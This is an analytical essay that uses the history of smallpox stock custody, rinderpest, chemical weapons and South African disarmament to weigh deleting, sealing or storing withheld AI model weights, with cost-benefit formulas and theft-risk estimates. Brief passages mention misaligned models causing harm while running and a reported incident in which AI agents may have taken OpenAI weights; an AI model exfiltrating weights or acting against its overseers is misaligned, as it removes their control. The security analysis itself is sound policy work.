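Governments have previously set dates for destroying the smallpox virus. The first date they missed was the end of 1993, and laboratories in the United States and Russia still hold the virus.

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century alone (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). The virus, *variola*, infects only people, so it could not survive in animals once vaccination had stopped its spread between people. The last person to catch it naturally was a hospital cook in Somalia in October 1977. In May 1980, the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), declared the disease eradicated.

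### From 75 laboratories to two

In the mid-1970s, about 75 laboratories reported holding variola. WHO couldn't compel them to give it up, so it asked them to destroy their samples or send them to a few approved centres. The request became more urgent in 1978, when Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, caught smallpox from a strain under study in her building and died. By 1984, the only laboratories that officially held the virus were the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and an institute in Moscow, whose collection moved in 1994 to VECTOR, a research centre in Siberia.

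Both laboratories need WHO's permission for any research on live variola, and WHO inspects them every two years. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), the organization's recommendations prohibit anyone from genetically engineering the virus or trying to make it from DNA, and no other laboratory may hold more than 20% of the virus's genome. South Africa destroyed its live variola in 1983 but kept cloned pieces of the DNA until January 2014, when it destroyed them in front of witnesses.

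One of the custodians had secretly made the virus into a weapon. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that the Soviet Union had stockpiled variola by the tonne, and VECTOR had belonged to that programme. WHO's inspections wouldn't necessarily catch a secret stockpile today, because they check how safely and securely the two laboratories handle the virus and don't look for stocks elsewhere.

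The arrangement also depends on the custodians' consent. The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026, and CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) announced that the country would deal with WHO only as far as needed to complete its exit. A WHO team still inspected the Atlanta laboratory three months later. WHO (2026) reports that the team found nothing requiring immediate correction and asked for a follow-up plan. The inspection is encouraging for anyone who wants international custody of weights, but the United States could have refused it.

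### The missed destruction dates

| Decision | Destruction date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 31 December 1993 | WHO's experts allowed more time for debate |
| 1994 | 30 June 1995 | WHO's Executive Board could not agree |
| 1996 | 30 June 1999 | The Assembly extended the deadline a month before it fell due |
| 1999 | End of 2002 | The Assembly dropped the date so that research could continue |
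| 2011 | None | The Assembly repeated that the stocks should go, once it could agree on a date |
| 2024 | None | The Assembly endorsed keeping them, with a review by 2029 |

The original plan was to sequence the smallpox genome before destroying the virus, so that a record would survive. Scientists had published complete sequences of two strains by 1994, but the work then expanded to other strains and kinds of research. WHO slides on the programme for 2020 to 2023 still list 88 unsequenced samples at VECTOR, which planned to sequence 50 of them. A condition such as "when the research is complete" can postpone destruction indefinitely, because researchers can always think of more to do.

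The fixed dates failed for a simpler reason. The governments that set each date could also change it, and they did so whenever it came close. The same could happen to a sealed model whose key holders have agreed to destroy their shares on a set date unless they vote to renew. Whether they keep the model depends more on the voting rule than on the date. If there are five holders, and each independently has a 70% chance of wanting to keep the model at each review, they will keep it 84% of the time when three votes are enough to renew, but only 17% of the time when renewal has to be unanimous.

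### Arguments for destroying and keeping the virus

Supporters of destruction point out that an accident or theft could release the virus from either laboratory. They add that science no longer needs it, because researchers have its full sequence and manufacturers make the vaccine from a related virus, *vaccinia*. Asher reports that a 2010 review commissioned by WHO found that the stocks serve no essential public health purpose. The People's Health Movement (PHM), a network of health activists, has repeatedly called for the stocks to be destroyed. Another worry is that permitted research may become more dangerous over time. Global Health Watch's *4.09 Smallpox eradication* describes governments' "grave concern" in 2005 at American plans to genetically engineer the virus.

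Supporters of keeping it answer that forgotten or secret stocks may exist elsewhere, so the world needs drugs and tests that work on the real virus. Synthetic biology strengthens this argument, in the view of Inger Damon of the CDC and two co-authors. As The Scientist reported in 2014, they argued that because someone could now recreate variola, more vaccine research was necessary and final destruction had become "problematic". (The CDC holds one of the two stocks, so Damon wasn't a neutral party.)

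The possibility of recreating variola doesn't clearly favour either destroying or keeping the official stocks. If a hostile laboratory can make the virus, destroying the stocks won't remove the threat. But a friendly laboratory could also make it if governments needed it and changed the rules, so there would be less reason to store it. Governments therefore have to weigh the risk of a leak from storage against the delay in recreating the virus. A developer deciding whether to delete a model faces much the same choice.

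WHO's advisory committee made more progress by considering each use separately. In 2018, most members saw no need to keep live variola for developing safer vaccines, beyond studies already approved. They were divided over diagnostic tests, and most thought the virus was still needed for antiviral drugs. The committee now advises by consensus that the two laboratories should keep the live virus, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. A 2024 study by the US National Academies took a similar approach, listing ways research on the live virus could help in an outbreak. Whether to destroy the virus was outside the study's scope, according to the National Academies' *Public Release Briefing Slides Future State of Smallpox*.

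### What the research has produced

The best-known result is tecovirimat, which in July 2018 became the first drug US regulators approved for smallpox. Russia has its own drug, NIOCH-14, from VECTOR. WHO dates its approval to 2022, but WAM's *Russia registers new locally developed smallpox drug Neokh-14* (2026) reports that what seems to be the same drug was registered in September 2026. The programme has also contributed to diagnostic tests and vaccines with fewer side effects.

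Some of this work has helped against *mpox*, a related disease formerly called monkeypox. From 2022 to 2024, 128 countries reported 124,753 confirmed cases, and many used smallpox vaccines to contain it. However, Dagens' *Smallpox eradication left an immunity gap, scientists warn* reports two trials in which the drug tecovirimat was safe but didn't help mpox patients recover faster. Nobody can run such a trial for smallpox because there are no patients, so US regulators relied on animals infected with related viruses to judge whether the drug worked.

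It is hard to tell how much of this progress needed live variola. The vaccines come from vaccinia, and other viruses can stand in for variola in much of the drug research. Live variola was most useful for confirming that a drug developed with substitutes also stopped variola in the laboratory. This gives some support to the plan to develop methods on weaker models and open the withheld one only for questions that researchers can't answer with the weaker ones.

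### The vials in Maryland

In mid-2014, staff clearing a storage room at the National Institutes of Health in Maryland found a box of old vials. Sixteen were labelled as variola, the smallpox virus, or looked as though they might contain it. The CDC found that six held freeze-dried virus that could still infect cells after about 60 years. Scientists sequenced the samples, one of which belonged to a previously unknown strain, and then destroyed all the vials in front of WHO staff and other witnesses.

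Supporters of keeping the virus could cite the discovery as proof that undeclared stocks exist. Those who wanted it destroyed could argue from the same discovery that even the US government can lose track of variola, and that scientists can record what is useful about a sample before destroying it.

The arithmetic of a clean-up suggests that the discovery shouldn't have been a great surprise. If each of 75 laboratories had a 99% chance of finding all its samples, the chance that at least one missed something was

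$$1 - 0.99^{75} \approx 0.53,$$

or 53%. A developer that searches 75 storage systems for copies of a model with the same reliability is just as likely to miss one. Like the vials, a forgotten checkpoint on a medium that has lasted will still work when somebody finds it.

### Horsepox from ordered DNA

Horsepox is a relative of variola that doesn't harm people and may be extinct in nature. Noyce, Lederman and Evans wanted to test it as a safer smallpox vaccine, but the only known specimen was unavailable (*Construction of an infectious horsepox virus vaccine from chemically synthesized DNA fragments*, 2018). The US Department of Agriculture had once held a sample but told Lederman it no longer did (Michigan Public, 2018). The team therefore ordered pieces of DNA that matched the published sequence and assembled them into a live virus, the largest anyone had built until then.

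The DNA cost about $100,000. Live Science's *People Could Make Smallpox from Scratch in a Lab, Scientists Warn* gives that figure as the cost of the whole project, and six months as its length. Scientific American's *Scientists Re-created an Extinct Virus* counts labour as an extra cost, which is more plausible.

Since variola belongs to the same family, the experiment weakened the case for relying on two guarded laboratories. Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, accept that synthetic biology compromises this way of securing a virus, but they insist that the work took advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, however, describes the method as within the ability of many molecular biologists. Noyce and Evans were defending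 their decision to publish, so they had a reason to stress the difficulty, though they also knew the work firsthand.

When guarding the object is no longer enough, governments can try to control what people need to make another. For viruses, this means controlling made-to-order DNA. Suppliers already check orders against the sequences of regulated pathogens, and the horsepox result led US officials and the industry to consider stricter and more consistent checks. The equivalent for a deleted model would be monitoring large collections of AI chips.

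Noyce and Evans report that gene synthesis became about 250 times cheaper in ten years, which works out at

$$250^{1/10} \approx 1.7$$

times a year. The computing needed to match a given AI model falls faster than that, by a factor of at least 3 a year in the estimates that Barnett cites. At that rate it would fall about 59,000-fold over ten years. Destroying a stock of virus therefore buys more time than deleting a model, at least while AI research continues at its present speed.

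### Rinderpest

Rinderpest, or cattle plague, is the only other disease people have eradicated. The last known outbreak was in Kenya in 2001, and international agencies declared the disease gone ten years later. In June 2019, the Pirbright Institute in England destroyed its archive of the virus, one of the largest in the world, after sequencing the strains. A few approved laboratories elsewhere still keep samples.

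Pirbright kept the virus's genetic sequence and destroyed its archived samples. The virus can no longer be stolen from that archive, but a skilled laboratory could recreate it from the sequence if a government decided that it had to. There is good evidence that this can be done quickly. In 2021, WHO's smallpox committee noted that a laboratory in one country had rebuilt the COVID-19 virus from its sequence before that country had reported any cases.

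This compromise isn't available for weights, because a complete description of a model's weights is the model itself, whereas a sequence only describes a virus. The nearest equivalent to the sequences Pirbright kept is the training code, settings and data, which the developer could use to train a similar model but not the same one. Researchers would therefore lose more from deletion than Pirbright did, because they could never study the same model again.

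### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997 and gave countries ten years to destroy their stocks. Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes, which took 26 years to destroy under inspection by the treaty's organisation, the OPCW. Russia finished in 2017, and the United States destroyed its last declared weapon in Kentucky in July 2023, more than 11 years after its extended deadline. The American programme cost around $40 billion. In 1985, the US Army had expected it to cost $1.7 billion and finish by 1994.

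Most of the time and money went into handling leaking shells and poisonous liquids without killing anyone, and into persuading nearby towns to accept the destruction plants. A developer can wipe a server without any of these problems.

Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention were thorough enough to let rival states trust that declared weapons were gone, but they couldn't show that each country had declared everything. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, which other countries helped to destroy. In April 2017, a sarin attack killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations held the Syrian government responsible. If inspectors could miss part of a stock that needed factories and warehouses, they are even more likely to miss a file containing a copy of an AI model.

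### South Africa's nuclear weapons

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret and had started on a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk decided to end the programme. Its engineers took the weapons apart in 1990 and 1991, before the country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and admitted inspectors. De Klerk did not tell parliament about the bombs until March 1993. By then the government had destroyed the designs and many other records, partly to prevent the knowledge from spreading.

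To work out what had happened, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency then interviewed former programme staff, examined leftover components and compared years of operating records from the enrichment plant with the uranium that South Africa still had. The government let them go wherever they asked. They found no sign that any weapon or material was missing. The case is still the best example of disarmament that outsiders checked afterwards.

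That outcome depended on records and on being able to account for the uranium. All the uranium that enters an enrichment plant leaves as product or waste or stays in the equipment, so inspectors can add up the amounts and check whether any is missing. Copies of a file can't be added up this way, so a developer that deletes a model before any outsider arrives can't count on being cleared in the same way, however open it is. It would do better to bring in witnesses before the deletion and to keep the training and storage logs, which are much less dangerous than bomb designs.

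### Similarities to weights

Frontier models, like the smallpox virus, have few official holders. A handful of developers train them, so an agreement on storage would need the consent of only those companies and their governments. The smallpox arrangement, which also relies on the consent of a few holders, has lasted more than 40 years despite its weak formal terms. It survived the collapse of the Soviet Union and the American exit from WHO.

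In all these cases, inspectors can reliably watch what a holder shows them but struggle to find what it hides or has forgotten. They also have to decide what to do about people who can make a replacement. The two variola collections are guarded, but WHO also restricted large pieces of the genome, and governments stockpiled vaccine. Similar precautions for a model would cover its checkpoints and training environments and include fixing the software flaws it can exploit.

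### Differences from weights

Theft of a model's weights is harder to contain than theft of a vial of variola. The thief can make perfect copies of the weights at once and sell them to any number of buyers, whereas growing the virus takes skill and could kill the thief. An accidental release is worse with the virus, because it spreads from person to person, while leaked weights do nothing until somebody loads them onto suitable chips.

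Variola also has almost no commercial value. The two laboratories can postpone a decision for decades at little cost, and no shareholders want the virus released. The owner of a withheld model may be losing billions of dollars in revenue. The debate over such a model will often be about whether to keep or release it, whereas the smallpox debate has been about whether to keep or destroy the virus. Forty years of quiet storage in Atlanta and Siberia are therefore weak evidence that a custodian could resist commercial pressure to release a model.

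The two dangers also change differently over time. Variola has become more dangerous since 1980, because most people under 45 have never had the vaccine. A model withheld for its hacking skill becomes less dangerous as people patch software and public models catch up, so a decision about it may matter little if governments put it off for two years.

Finally, nature can produce new threats related to smallpox. Variola had no animal reservoir, but mpox does, and mpox outbreaks have given the stored variola virus a practical use that few people expected in 1980. A deleted model, by contrast, can return only if someone kept a copy or trains another. The research case for keeping a withheld model is therefore strongest when competitors are about to build something similar, because studying the withheld model would help everyone prepare. This case would be much weaker if a pause stopped all such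 training.

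## Weighing the options against each other

A developer that deletes a withheld model accepts a known loss in return for a smaller chance of theft. Deletion is worthwhile if

$$(p_{\text{keep}} - p_{\text{delete}}) \times H > q \times C + R.$$

Here *p*(keep) is the chance that somebody steals the model during the pause if the developer keeps it, and *p*(delete) is the chance that somebody gets it even if the developer deletes it, for example from a forgotten copy. *H* is the harm from a theft, in dollars. On the other side of the comparison, *q* is the chance that anyone will want the model again, *C* is the cost of retraining and delay, and *R* is the value of the lost safety research.

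Suppose there is an 80% chance of wanting the model back, retraining and delay would cost $1 billion, and the lost research is worth $200 million. Deletion then costs

$$0.8 \times \$1 \text{ billion} + \$0.2 \text{ billion} = \$1 \text{ billion}.$$

If anything, the figure for retraining and delay is low, since repeating a run like GPT-6 Astra's might cost that much on its own.

Suppose that over a one-year pause the risk of theft is 2% in ordinary laboratory storage and 0.5% after deletion. Deletion removes 1.5 percentage points of risk, so it is worth its $1 billion cost if a theft would do more than about $67 billion of harm ($1 billion ÷ 0.015). But if the alternative is cold storage under a split key, with a risk of 0.6%, deletion removes only 0.1 percentage points, and the harm would have to exceed $1 trillion. Moving the weights off working servers provides most of the protection,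 and a developer can do that without destroying them.

*H* should include only the harm that the theft adds, so it is close to zero if the thief could have downloaded an equally capable model. The rule also leaves out thefts after the pause, because a restored model and a retrained one would both be exposed to them.

### The options side by side

The percentages in this table are assumptions for a one-year pause, chosen to make the options comparable. The first six options include 0.5 percentage points for copies that the developer failed to find. The split key adds about 0.1 points for the yearly chance that a thief gets three of the five shares.

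| Option | Theft risk | Permanent loss | Cost and delay of return | Research access | What outsiders can verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laboratory storage | 2% | Negligible | None | Full | Almost nothing |
| Cold storage, developer holds the key | 1% | Small, with a backup of the key | Days to weeks | None while stored | That a package matches a published digest |
| Cold storage, 3-of-5 split key | 0.6% | 0.12% | Days to weeks, if three holders agree | Occasional approved sessions | The digest, and every request to the holders |
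| Time-lock on the tapes | 0.6% until the date, then higher | High if the lock relies on a network that may close | Nothing before the date | None before the date | The date, if they watched the developer destroy the key |
| Government custody of the only copy and its key | 1% | Small, but the government may refuse to return it | Weeks or more, after an official decision | Up to the government | That a container is still sealed, if the government admits inspectors |
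| Deletion of weights, checkpoints and variants | 0.5% | Certain | Months, and $1 billion | Saved transcripts and test results only | That particular machines are empty |
| Deletion of the other residual artifacts too | 0.4% | Certain | Longer, and $3 billion | Almost none | That particular machines are empty |

To rank all seven, a developer can add the expected harm from theft to each option's other costs and choose the lowest total. Suppose that sealing the model for a year delays research at a cost of $50 million. Guards and the small chance of losing the key bring the cost of the split-key option to about $52 million. Moving from ordinary storage to a split key removes 1.4 points of risk, so it pays once the harm exceeds

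$$\$52 \text{ million} \div 0.014 \approx \$3.7 \text{ billion}.$$

Counting the $52 million also lowers the level of harm above which deletion beats the split key, from $1 trillion to about $950 billion. The widest deletion costs another $1.6 billion on average, because the developer would lose the base model and environments behind other products. It reduces the risk by only another 0.1 percentage points, so it is worth the extra cost only if the harm would exceed $1.6 trillion.

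| Harm from a theft | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Below $3.7 billion | Ordinary laboratory storage |
| $3.7 billion to $950 billion | Cold storage with a split key |
| $950 billion to $1.6 trillion | Deletion of weights, checkpoints and variants |
| Above $1.6 trillion | Deletion of the other residual artifacts too |

The remaining options never rank first on these numbers. Cold storage under one key and government custody cost about as much as a split key and carry more risk, though a government that guards the tapes without holding the key does as well as any other vault. A time-lock alone also shuts researchers out until the set date, and a squaring puzzle may fail early. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that new guidance from the US National Security Agency suggests even 3,072-bit RSA, which relies on factoring as the puzzle does, may serve only as a stopgap.

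### Published estimates of theft

Nobody seems to have published a yearly probability of theft that could replace the 2%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. (There have been leaks. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time, which came from Meta and Mistral. In both cases outsiders already had the weights legitimately.)

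The absence of known thefts is weak evidence of safety. If five frontier developers had each faced an 18% yearly risk of theft for three years, or 15 developer-years in total, the chance of no thefts would still be 0.82¹⁵, or about 5%. So the record can't rule out a risk nine times the assumed risk. At 18%, deletion would beat ordinary storage once the harm exceeded about $6 billion. States may also have stolen weights without anyone finding out.

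RAND's experts used a 1-to-5 scale to rate the feasibility of different ways to steal model weights, but their scores can't be converted into a yearly risk of theft. Each score is for a single operation against an average technology company with basic security, and an attack counts as a success if it gets the thief one step closer to the weights. The experts also disagreed most about state attackers.

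*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, defines a security level as a 95% chance of stopping a matching attacker from stealing the weights within two months. A developer that barely met this standard and faced three such attempts in a year would have a 14% chance of losing its weights. The forecast also assumes that 0.5% to 1% of staff with access to research secrets are compromised, loosely based on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project. If 1% of the people handling a sealed model were compromised, a team of ten would have a 9.6% chance of including at least one of them and a 0.4% chance of including two. These figures support two-person rules, but they also suggest that 0.1 points is optimistic if the key holders all come from the developer's staff.

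Current security gives little reason to think 2% is too high. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below RAND's third level, SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the report relied on two unnamed people and that Reuters couldn't verify it. But Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who had studied the companies' security and agreed that neither was fully at SL3.

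Forecasting sites don't help much in estimating the risk of weight theft. On Metaculus, 14 forecasters gave a 7% chance of confirmation before 2027 that the agents in July's Hugging Face incident took OpenAI weights. A tiny play-money market, *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights*, stood at 50% for the period before 2030, but such markets often start at 50%. Both forecasts also depend on public confirmation, which may never come. Brown and colleagues describe the risk of weight theft as poorly understood, and that description is still fair.

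### Published estimates of harm

Estimates of harm are no better, because they concern AI in general. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The harm from such events could vary widely. At about $13 million per life, close to the value US transport regulators use, 50 deaths come to $650 million, around a hundredth of the $67 billion needed to justify deletion over ordinary storage.

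A stolen model probably wouldn't add $67 billion in ordinary cybercrime losses quickly either. The same survey's median forecast for losses reported to the FBI in 2031 was $70 billion if AI advances rapidly and $46 billion if it advances slowly. That $24 billion difference is for all AI systems together, and one stolen model would have to add that much a year for nearly three years to reach $67 billion. But reported losses leave out much of the harm a state could do with a hacking model, such as shutting down a power grid.

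Biological misuse could reach the threshold more easily. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* summarises a survey in which the median expert expected the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths to rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI met certain benchmarks. At $13 million per life, 100,000 deaths come to $1.3 trillion, so the increase of 1.2 percentage points adds an expected loss of about $16 billion a year. If a stolen model caused the whole increase, the expected loss would pass $67 billion in a little over four years. Attributing the whole increase to one model probably overstates its share, but an epidemic could also kill far more than 100,000 people.

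The most extreme outcomes can outweigh all of this. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of the world's population would cost more than $10 quadrillion at the same value per life. If a theft made that catastrophe more likely by one in 10,000, the expected harm would be about $1 trillion, enough to justify deleting even a model under a split key. If the increase were only one in a million, the expected harm would be about $11 billion, and sealing would be better. Nobody has a good way to determine which probability is closer to the truth, and people who disagree about deletion may be disagreeing about this probability.

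### Why the developer withheld the model

The table changes the inputs to suit different reasons for withholding a model. The retraining cost stays at $1 billion.

| Reason | Changed inputs | Deletion beats ordinary storage above | Deletion beats a split key above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | None | $67 billion | $1 trillion |
| Misalignment | 30% chance of wanting the model; research worth $1 billion | $87 billion | $1.3 trillion |
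| Weak security | Model certain to be wanted; 10% theft risk in ordinary storage | $13 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| No plan to release | 10% chance of wanting the model | $20 billion | $300 billion |

If the danger is misuse, the type of misuse matters more than the cost of retraining. The case for deletion is strongest for a model with exceptional biological skill, because that skill stays dangerous for much longer than hacking skill.

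The developer of a misaligned model may prefer to train a corrected version and never deploy the original. Deleting the original would still lose more research than deletion would in the other cases. Ordinary storage is a poor choice because a misaligned model can do harm while running, even if nobody steals it. The best option is to keep the model in a hardened research environment, then seal it once the main experiments are done.

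The case for sealing is clearest when a developer's only problem is weak security. The developer wants the model back and can keep the weights offline until the defences are ready. Some of those defences are outside its control. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems as the most important security priority.

The last row applies to models like Anthropic's "Model 2". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), it is one of many exploratory versions that the company trains but doesn't intend to release. Such models are the best candidates for deletion because few people would want them back. It would be reasonable for developers to routinely delete most of them and keep only those with research value.

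### The length of the pause

In a one-month pause, ordinary storage carries only a twelfth of the yearly risk. Deletion would remove about 0.125 points, and the developer would almost certainly want the model back, so the harm would have to exceed

$$\$1.2 \text{ billion} \div 0.00125 = \$960 \text{ billion}.$$

Deletion therefore makes little sense for pauses like those of 2026. Even sealing may not be worth the interruption to research.

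A long pause gives thieves more time. Over ten years, the 0.1-point gap between a split key and deletion grows to about 1 point, so deletion would pay above $100 billion if nothing else changed. But if AI research continues, the model also becomes less valuable to a thief. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the fall in the cost of training an equivalent model at about fourfold a year, and points out that a thief still has to pay to run the stolen one. If the harm from a theft falls equally fast, ten years of storage carries only a third more expected harm than the first year does:

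$$1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{16} + \dots \approx 1.33.$$

If a pause stops all research, the harm doesn't fall over time, so ten years carries ten times as much as one. Deletion therefore looks best in long, strict pauses, even though these also keep retraining expensive. Such pauses don't seem likely soon. Forecasters at Sentinel, a group that tracks global risks, put the chance of the US Senate succeeding in pausing the country's AI development before 2029 at 5.2% without a treaty with China and 19% with one.

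### Rivals with equal models

A few rivals with equally capable closed models change the result surprisingly little. Suppose four rivals each have a 2% yearly risk of theft. The chance that thieves get at least one of the five models is 9.6%. If one developer deletes its copy, that falls to 8.2%. The deletion still removes 1.4 points, and the threshold rises only from $67 billion to $72 billion. (Rivals also make the delay more costly, since they can take the developer's customers.)

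One equally capable model that anyone can download matters far more than four closed ones, because it would remove the need to steal the withheld model. No open-weight model had matched the best hacking models by the summer of 2026. Moonshot AI claims that its open-weight Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software from scratch, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. But British and American government testers found it "significantly below" the newest frontier models in preliminary cyber tests, as Sentinel reported in July. A developer should compare models on the skill that led it to withhold its own, since an open model may match the withheld one at programming but not at hacking.

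### A combined arrangement

For a dangerous model that its developer may want again, the options work better together:

1. From the first day of training, the developer encrypts every checkpoint under a key used only for that model and logs where each copy goes.
2. When it decides to withhold the model, it stops all other use and moves the most urgent safety research into a hardened environment for a fixed period, such as eight weeks. Outside evaluators watch.
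3. Staff prepare an encrypted package, publish its digest and rehearse a full restoration.
4. They split the key so that any opening needs two of three developer staff and three of five outsiders, who are based in several countries.
5. One set of tapes goes to a commercial vault and another to a government laboratory. Neither has any part of the key.
6. In front of witnesses, the developer deletes all other copies of the weights, including checkpoints and variants. It keeps the code and the base model, unless the base model is dangerous too.
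7. The holders open the package only for research questions that weaker models can't answer, inside an enclave in an isolated room. Staff wipe the machine and change the key after each session.
8. Every year, the holders apply the decision rule again with current figures. After three years they destroy their shares unless both groups vote to continue.

Restoration also requires both groups to consent and the developer to meet a security standard agreed before the model was sealed. The three-year limit suits a pause in which research continues, because by then an equivalent model should be much cheaper to train.

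Research accounts for much of the remaining risk. Five research sessions, each with a 0.1% risk, would raise the total from about 0.5% to 1%. Deletion would then be worthwhile if the potential harm exceeded $200 billion, so the holders should approve only sessions likely to produce something valuable.

The strongest argument against the whole arrangement is that it relies on key holders to keep refusing under pressure. The calculation for the split key treats thefts as independent events, but in a war a government could compel many holders at once. Suppose there is a 2% yearly chance that the developer's own government does this and uses the model as harmfully as a thief would. With the five research sessions, deletion would then remove 2.5 percentage points of risk and be worthwhile if the misuse would cause more than $40 billion in harm.

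Placing the outside shares in different countries, so that no government can reach more than two of the five, would partly protect against seizure. But the home government may forbid this, and its allies might cooperate with it in a crisis. A government could also order the developer to train the model again, but that would take months and many people would know about it. A developer that chooses deletion to avoid a seizure would have to act before a crisis, because destroying the weights after an order to hand them over would probably be illegal.
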